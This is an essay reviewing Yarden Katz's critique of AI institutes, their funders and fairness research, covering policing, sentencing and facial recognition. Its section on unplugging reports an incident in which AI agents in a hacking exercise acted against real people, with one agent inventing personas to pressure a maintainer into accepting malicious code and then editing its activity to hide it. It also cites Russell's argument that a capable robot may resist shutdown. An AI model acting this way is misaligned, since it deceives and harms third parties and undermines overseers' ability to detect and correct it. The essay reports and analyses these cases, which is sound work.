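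Katz argues that AI companies combine the two ideas. They choose the data and the rewards, decide when the system is working, and then describe its results as beyond human control. He doesn't show that engineers learned this from Hayek. The parallel is also imperfect, because a company can retrain or withdraw its model, while no one can retrain a market. That difference makes the company more answerable for the results, which helps Katz's case.

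Katz is less convincing on whether people can understand these systems. He grants that a trained network may not yield a readable rule, but denies that networks are uniquely indecipherable. He cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who compared any large program to a bureaucracy whose decisions its own programmers cannot trace. He adds that many networks are forms of regression, an old statistical method that nobody considers mysterious. But a regression with ten coefficients is far easier to interpret than a network with billions of weights, so the technical problem is larger than he allows.

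The mathematician Steven Strogatz, whom Katz criticises, went to the other extreme. In 2018 he imagined an oracle called "AlphaInfinity" whose answers scientists could check but never understand, leaving them as spectators. Mathematics in 2026 has gone differently so far. In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve a basic logic problem. Anthropic reported that its model found the core algorithm with no human input, but researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

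### Katz on existential risk

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced systems destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Katz treats the idea as a product of the forgeries about superhuman and self-directing machines, and asks what talking about it accomplishes. He does not examine the arguments for it in any detail.

He thinks one effect is to make superintelligence seem close. Tegmark cites a survey in which AI researchers expected that machines would probably reach overall human ability by 2040–50, and gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. Katz remarks that the experts disagree only about details, and that the preoccupation with dates itself suggests superintelligence is viable or near. He also complains that Elon Musk could call AI "our biggest existential threat" without anyone expecting him to name a system. The complaint about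 Musk is fair, but people's interest in a forecast doesn't affect its accuracy, and after the proofs of 2026 the survey's dates no longer look too early.

Katz also objects to talk of autonomy. He told Sirvent that pundits who call warfare nearly automated make it seem beyond political control, and draw attention to the insides of computers instead of the institutions that use them. The warning is sound for warfare, because officers and politicians decide which weapons to use. It fits the campaign against existential risk less well, because campaigners often name the companies they hold responsible. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs. Musk signed it and announced his own AI company that July, which would confirm Katz's suspicions.

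Katz's remaining charge is that Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, repeat familiar free-market ideology, as he says Kaplan does. Tegmark attributes rising inequality mainly to technology, which he says rewards "the educated", and plays down tax cuts and globalisation. He advises young people to become entrepreneurs, lawyers, doctors or scientists. Bostrom considers education "probably subject to diminishing returns".

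The description suits Tegmark better than Bostrom. By Katz's own account, Bostrom was discussing education as a way to acquire superintelligence, and a person can doubt that schools will produce superhuman minds while wanting them well funded. Tegmark's views on tax also have no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Katz's criticism is stronger when it addresses Tegmark's remark that Europeans conquered Africa and the Americas because they had better technology, and his suggestion that a superintelligent civilisation might absorb its neighbours and leave them "better off". This is an oddly optimistic use of colonial history, which is much better suited to warning about what stronger powers do to weaker ones.

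Katz writes little about the organisations involved, so the book's case against existential-risk advocates is mostly directed at a few authors. Katz mentions in a note that the University of California, Berkeley, began a $5.5 million AI initiative in 2016 with money from the "Elon Musk–funded Future of Life foundation" and from a foundation created by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The book's index has no entry for Open Philanthropy or for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed.

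### "Computers can always be unplugged"

In the DigiLabour interview, Katz said that algorithms are inert, that they cannot jump out of a computer and put someone in prison, and that "computers can always be unplugged". He was talking about biased sentencing software, and he was right about that, because judges and guards are the ones who imprison people. Many others have made the same remark to people who fear an AI takeover, though Katz was not replying to them.

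In a well-known reply, Stuart Russell, who leads the Berkeley centre in Katz's note, argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it has no desire to survive. A more mundane difficulty is that people have to notice something is wrong before they switch a machine off.

An incident in July 2026 bears on both points. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and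 invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

Unplugging worked once the alert came, and staff stopped every run within an hour. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that kept them away from the institute's other systems. But the activity had begun on July 25, and the alert came on July 28, when general security monitoring happened to flag unusual traffic. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, though it judged that several cases had come close to causing some.

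"Inert" is harder to defend, because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why it did. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. These experiments show that a program can pursue a task by means its operators never chose, though not that it would resist being switched off, as Russell's argument predicts.

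Katz's point about responsibility still holds. UK AISI had switched on internet access, disabled the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs misconfigured the setup so that the agent wrongly believed the task had no legitimate solution. It accepted that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour. A few months later, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examined the model's failure to respect limits as a further cause. Talk of autonomous agents evidently does not have to hide an institution's part in what they do, although here the institution chose to disclose it.

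Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in UK AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. UK AISI had judged the risk acceptable for weaker models, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

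## AI institutes, their funders and fairness reform

Katz says little about the organisations that work on existential risk. He directs much more of the book at universities and think tanks that promise to make AI ethical or fair, even though many people there share his dislike of racism and corporate power. He wanted to know why so many people had suddenly started talking about ethical AI.

### The AI expert industry

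Katz uses the term "AI expert industry" for the academics, journalists, think tanks and companies that organised themselves around the label "AI". He chose "industry" because people from unrelated fields so readily refit their work to a new label. For example, copyright lawyers start writing about AI and copyright, and defence analysts about AI and national security. Katz told Sirvent that in his book he tries to understand why institutions and professional experts are so invested in the idea that AI is a powerful force reshaping the world.

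Funding is a large part of Katz's explanation, though he does not accuse anyone of taking bribes. Foundations and companies offer multimillion-dollar grants for research on how AI will transform society and how partnerships with business can make the transformation ethical. An applicant who doubts that AI is transforming society is unlikely to win one. Funders therefore don't need to censor anyone, because the institutes most likely to get the money already agree with them. INCITE!, an organisation of radical feminists of colour, calls this arrangement the "non-profit industrial complex" and argues that it manages dissent to protect capitalism.

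This is a plausible account of how researchers choose their questions, but it does not show that their answers are wrong, because a program's error rate is the same whoever pays for the measurement. Katz thinks the grants imposed the premise that AI is important, and that premise has held up. Many people without grants now believe it because they have watched AI write software and prove famous conjectures, so it is harder than it was in 2020 to attribute the belief to funding.

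### Harvard and AI Now

In 2017 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab jointly received $7.6 million to study the "ethics and governance" of AI. The backers included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The director of the center's AI initiative had been a global policy lead at Google. According to Katz, scholars rebranded themselves as AI experts after the grant. He held an unpaid fellowship there in 2016–17, so he was well placed to notice, but he doesn't say how many scholars changed subject or whether their conclusions changed.

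AI Now had a more critical reputation. It opened at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI, with money from Microsoft and Google. One co-founder, Kate Crawford, worked at Microsoft, and the other, Meredith Whittaker, worked at Google until July 2019. Katz observes that AI Now criticised Amazon's treatment of workers but did not examine Microsoft as closely. Amazon was not one of its main backers. This comparison is more informative than the list of donors because it concerns what the institute published.

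Whittaker helped organise the walkout of Google employees in November 2018. The following April, she said Google had told her to give up her work at AI Now if she wanted to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating against her. Her role in the walkout makes it hard to see her as Google's mouthpiece, but the ultimatum she described is the kind of pressure Katz worries about.

The AI Now Institute says it has been independent since mid-2022 and no longer takes money from corporate donors, including technology companies. Foundations now fund it, and it says it lets no funder, past or present, dictate its research or influence its findings. Crawford was no longer active there by June 2024, according to InfluenceWatch, but Whittaker remains its chief advisor. Any institute would say that its funders have no influence, so the decision to give up corporate money is more convincing than the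 assurance. Katz would probably not be satisfied, because in the DigiLabour interview he names foundations, such as the Ford Foundation, as part of the same non-profit system.

### From MIT's donor to evictions

Katz's main example of the funding behind "ethical AI" is MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, which opened in September 2019. MIT raised $1 billion for it, of which Stephen Schwarzman, chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, committed $350 million. Months before the college opened, MIT held a celebration and invited Henry Kissinger to speak. Kissinger, Richard Nixon's secretary of state, had recently written in The Atlantic that AI might end the Age of Reason. About three hundred people protested on campus on February 28, 2019, and one group later took a large inflatable missile marked "complicit" to the president's office.

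Katz also discusses the donor's business, Blackstone, which has bought housing in the Americas, Europe and Asia, raised rents and evicted tenants who could not pay. The UN's housing adviser named it as a major contributor to a global housing crisis. Universities acquire property too. Harvard has spent about $1 billion on farmland, by one estimate, and owns perhaps 300,000 hectares in the Cerrado, a Brazilian region next to the Amazon. Katz reports that Harvard's subsidiaries there acquired land from *grileiros*, who drive out indigenous communities and sell their land with fraudulent titles. One resident said that pesticide sprayed from aeroplanes had destroyed local people's crops.

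Katz documents these holdings with newspaper reports and an investigation by two campaign groups, and nobody disputes that Schwarzman paid for the college. He infers that AI initiatives "sanction" the evictions and land purchases and help to hide them. But he identifies no eviction or purchase that depended on an AI centre, and by his own account universities were taking land long before anyone spoke of AI. He connects AI to the holdings by calling both nebulous and opaque. However, people are vague about AI because they disagree about what the word means, while the owners of a holding company know what it owns and prefer not to say.

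A large gift can improve a donor's reputation whether or not it funds AI. Schwarzman also gave Oxford £150 million, which Katz describes as more money for ethical AI, but the protesters at Oxford objected to it as funding for a new humanities centre. At MIT, the celebration prompted people to talk about Blackstone and rents in Boston, so it publicised what Katz thinks it concealed.

### Carceral-positive logic

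Katz uses the term "carceral-positive logic" ("carceral" means relating to prisons) to describe reform that makes policing and prison technology look progressive without challenging prisons. In the DigiLabour interview, he contrasts it with open support for harsh policing, such as Donald Trump's calls for "law and order". He thinks such reform also enlarges the system, because reformers ask for more data, audits and experts.

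Katz takes an extreme example from the activist and scholar Angela Davis. Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff, put women as well as men in chain gangs and called himself an "equal opportunity incarcerator". Katz says that fairness researchers are very different from Arpaio, but he thinks they too risk extending a cruel system in the name of equality.

Katz's longest example is predictive policing, in which software uses police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. In AI Now's *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford studied police departments that were already under federal investigation. They argued that unlawful policing produces "dirty data", which corrupts the forecasts. Katz objects that the word "dirty" makes bad policing sound like an exception. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* criticised Chicago's police for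 unlawful uses of stop-and-frisk, for instance, but not for the practice itself.

Much of this is an argument from silence. Lawyers often attack the worst cases first because those are the easiest to win, and showing that forecasts built on unlawful arrests are worthless does not mean endorsing forecasts built on lawful ones. Katz also says the press presented the report under a headline about AI, but the Smithsonian article he cites appeared in March 2018, a year before the report.

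Katz is more persuasive about AI Now's 2018 plan for "algorithmic impact assessments". Public agencies would tell residents about the software they used, outside researchers would audit it, and companies would go on selling it. Researchers like those at AI Now would have gained work from the plan whether or not policing shrank.

Katz's other major example, deportation, involves very little that anyone would call AI. When a local jail takes someone's fingerprints, the FBI passes them to the Department of Homeland Security, which checks them against immigration records. Mijente, a group that campaigns for migrants, published a report on the cloud-computing companies that make this sharing possible. Katz contrasts Mijente with Data & Society, another research centre that Microsoft backed, which took part in a conference with the US Justice Department. The conference recommended making criminal-justice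 data easier to link, and Katz interprets this as a call for the kind of data sharing that helps immigration officers find people. The comparison is unfair because the recommendation was about open data for journalists, businesses and non-profits. Publishing figures on police conduct is very different from sending a prisoner's fingerprints to the immigration authorities.

### Sentencing scores

Courts in several American states use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges consider the score in sentencing. Katz says the software systematically gives African Americans higher scores. Researchers have responded by asking how to measure and reduce the bias. Katz has said since 2017 that this work distracts from the prisons.

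The question of bias can be absorbing, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a program labels people in two groups as high-risk or low-risk. In each group, police later rearrest 60% of those labeled high-risk and 20% of those labeled low-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Never rearrested | 600 | 720 |
| Never rearrested, but labelled high-risk | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

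The labels mean the same thing in both groups, which is fair by one reasonable definition. But among people the police never rearrest, those in group A are three times as likely to be labeled high-risk, which is unfair by another. If the groups have different rearrest rates, no program that wrongly labels some people high-risk can satisfy both definitions. Better data will not remove the conflict, and the rearrest rates depend partly on where the police patrol. Experts could argue about such a table for years while just as many people remained in prison.

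Whether they neglect the prisons is an empirical question, and Katz offers no evidence that they do. A finding of bias may equally lead someone to distrust the whole court. It also matters to defendants who face sentencing now, while prisons still exist.

### Facial recognition

Katz's main target here is *Gender Shades* (2018), a study by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft. They gathered photographs of faces, sorted them by skin tone and sex, and ran them through three companies' programs that label faces as male or female. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 35%, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. In a video poem, "AI, Ain't I a Woman?", Buolamwini showed such a program labelling the anti-lynching campaigner Ida B. Wells as male.

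Katz objects that the study gave companies a score to improve, though he does not dispute the errors it found. He also argues that software that recognises dark faces better will make it easier to watch the people police already watch most. He gives good examples of companies using the argument for fairness. Google collected images of black homeless people's faces in Atlanta and said it wanted its product to work across skin tones. An Israeli company that Microsoft backed, whose systems track Palestinians in the West Bank, also promised technology without racial or gender bias. Katz prefers the view of Nabil Hassein, who argued that black people might gain some temporary protection from software that fails to recognise them.

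A follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), supports part of this. In it, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three companies had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Yet the same kind of evidence also helped people who wanted to get rid of the technology. Buolamwini called for a moratorium on government use when she testified to Congress in May 2019. In June 2020, Boston's city council banned the city from using facial recognition, and councillors behind the ban cited the technology's inaccuracy on people of colour.

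Katz could fairly respond that if errors are the only reason for banning facial recognition, the ban loses its justification once companies fix them. San Francisco's lawmakers avoided this weakness in 2019 because they objected to continuous government monitoring as well as to racial injustice. Campaigners can use an audit as one part of their case.

Katz makes a related complaint about Black in AI, which Gebru co-founded to bring more black people into the field. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored its meetings, and he doubts that a more diverse staff would change what such companies build. He is probably right that hiring alone would not. But Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 suggests that a sponsor cannot count on the loyalty of the people it hires, though it can get rid of them. She left after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google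 had fired her, and the company said it had accepted her resignation.

### When critics change their minds

In the DigiLabour interview, Katz says that experts first wanted to fix facial recognition and supported bans only after activists in several cities had demanded them. He sees this as part of a longer pattern in which experts talked about "ethics", then "bias", then "power", and recently adopted the word "abolition". He regards each shift as an adaptation to protest that leaves the underlying institutions unchanged, like the revisions that keep a racial order's "makeshift patchwork" in use.

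Katz's argument leaves the experts no way to prove him wrong. He treats auditing software as helping the police, and calling for a ban as adapting. But people also change their position because someone has persuaded them, which is presumably what the activists hoped for. Katz needs a way to distinguish persuasion from co-option.

Katz criticises the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, for refusing to support a ban on private uses of facial recognition. He also describes a dispute in June 2019 over a privacy conference at Berkeley that Microsoft sponsored with Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Mijente petitioned the university to cut its ties with Palantir. AI Now circulated the petition and its co-director signed a letter making the same demand, but the petition did not mention Microsoft. These examples suggest that Katz expects sincere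 critics to oppose their own funders and to support bans that cost companies business.

That standard is reasonable, but Katz's case for applying it to the Berkeley dispute is weak. Mijente wrote the petition, campaigners often choose a single target, and Katz has no evidence that AI Now persuaded anyone to spare Microsoft.

By the same standard, AI Now has moved some way towards Katz's position. It has given up corporate money, and it now lists the concentration of power in very few companies among the things it wants to change. In the institute's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*, its co-director Sarah Myers West says that the rollout of AI is pushing down wages and harming the environment. Katz had accused such centres of never asking whether AI should be used, but West wants the public to have a voice in "whether and under what conditions" anyone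 uses it.

AI Now still does the kind of policy work Katz distrusts. It testified to New York's city council in October 2026 and published a guest report on AI companies' corporate structures the next month. But if Katz would call every position that stops short of his own an "adaptation", the word means little more than that he disagrees.

### Refusal

Katz uses "refusal" to mean withdrawing from AI and the institutions that sustain it, an idea he takes from the anthropologist Audra Simpson. In *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), she writes about Mohawks who refuse American and Canadian citizenship because they already belong to a nation of their own. Their refusal also affirms their membership in that nation, and Katz hopes that refusing AI could be a way of affirming something too.

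In the final chapter of *Artificial Whiteness*, Katz suggests dissolving universities' AI partnerships and spending their resources on repairing communities and returning land to indigenous peoples. He does not want a new academic field of "critical" AI studies, because he thinks it would give the expert industry another way to justify itself. He is drawn instead to what Stefano Harney and Fred Moten call the "undercommons", where people study and plan together inside a university without seeking its approval.

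Katz takes his image of refusal from *Moby-Dick*, in which Captain Ahab turns down an invitation to board the *Bachelor*, a ship full of valuable whale oil. Ahab is an odd model for a political movement, since he goes on to get almost his entire crew killed. But Katz says that Ahab's folly was to think he could take on the whale alone, and that refusal has to be collective.

A better model is the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a volunteer group that opposes surveillance by the Los Angeles police. Many of its organisers live in heavily policed neighbourhoods. In *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), the coalition declined to recommend reforms, transparency or oversight, because it regards policing as "flawed by design". Its members still studied the software. They explained the main equation in PredPol, a predictive policing program, and traced its history. Academics had developed models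 of how people forage, applied them to insurgents in Iraq for the US military, and then applied them to crime in Los Angeles. The coalition also asked residents what they needed, and many wanted food, shelter and places for children to play. Hamid Khan, one of its members, dismissed AI Now's work on dirty data, saying that of course the data was dirty and that nobody could clean it.

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing cost. The year before, after protests by the coalition, the department's inspector general had reviewed the program and could not determine whether it worked. An official audit and a campaign that rejected reform therefore both worked against the program, which is not what Katz's sharp contrast between experts and activists would suggest.

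Katz deliberately leaves much open. He told DigiLabour that committed groups, not an individual author, should decide how to challenge AI, and that they would have to ask whether computation should exist at all. In a note to the last chapter, he considers building a science of thought free of empire and capital, and writes, "I don't really know how to do that, but maybe you do."

Katz is sensibly modest about the distant future, but he says little about who is able to refuse. A professor can turn down a grant from Google, but a defendant can't refuse a risk score, and someone walking past a police camera can't opt out of facial recognition. They depend on judges and legislators to remove the software, and those officials may well ask for an audit first.
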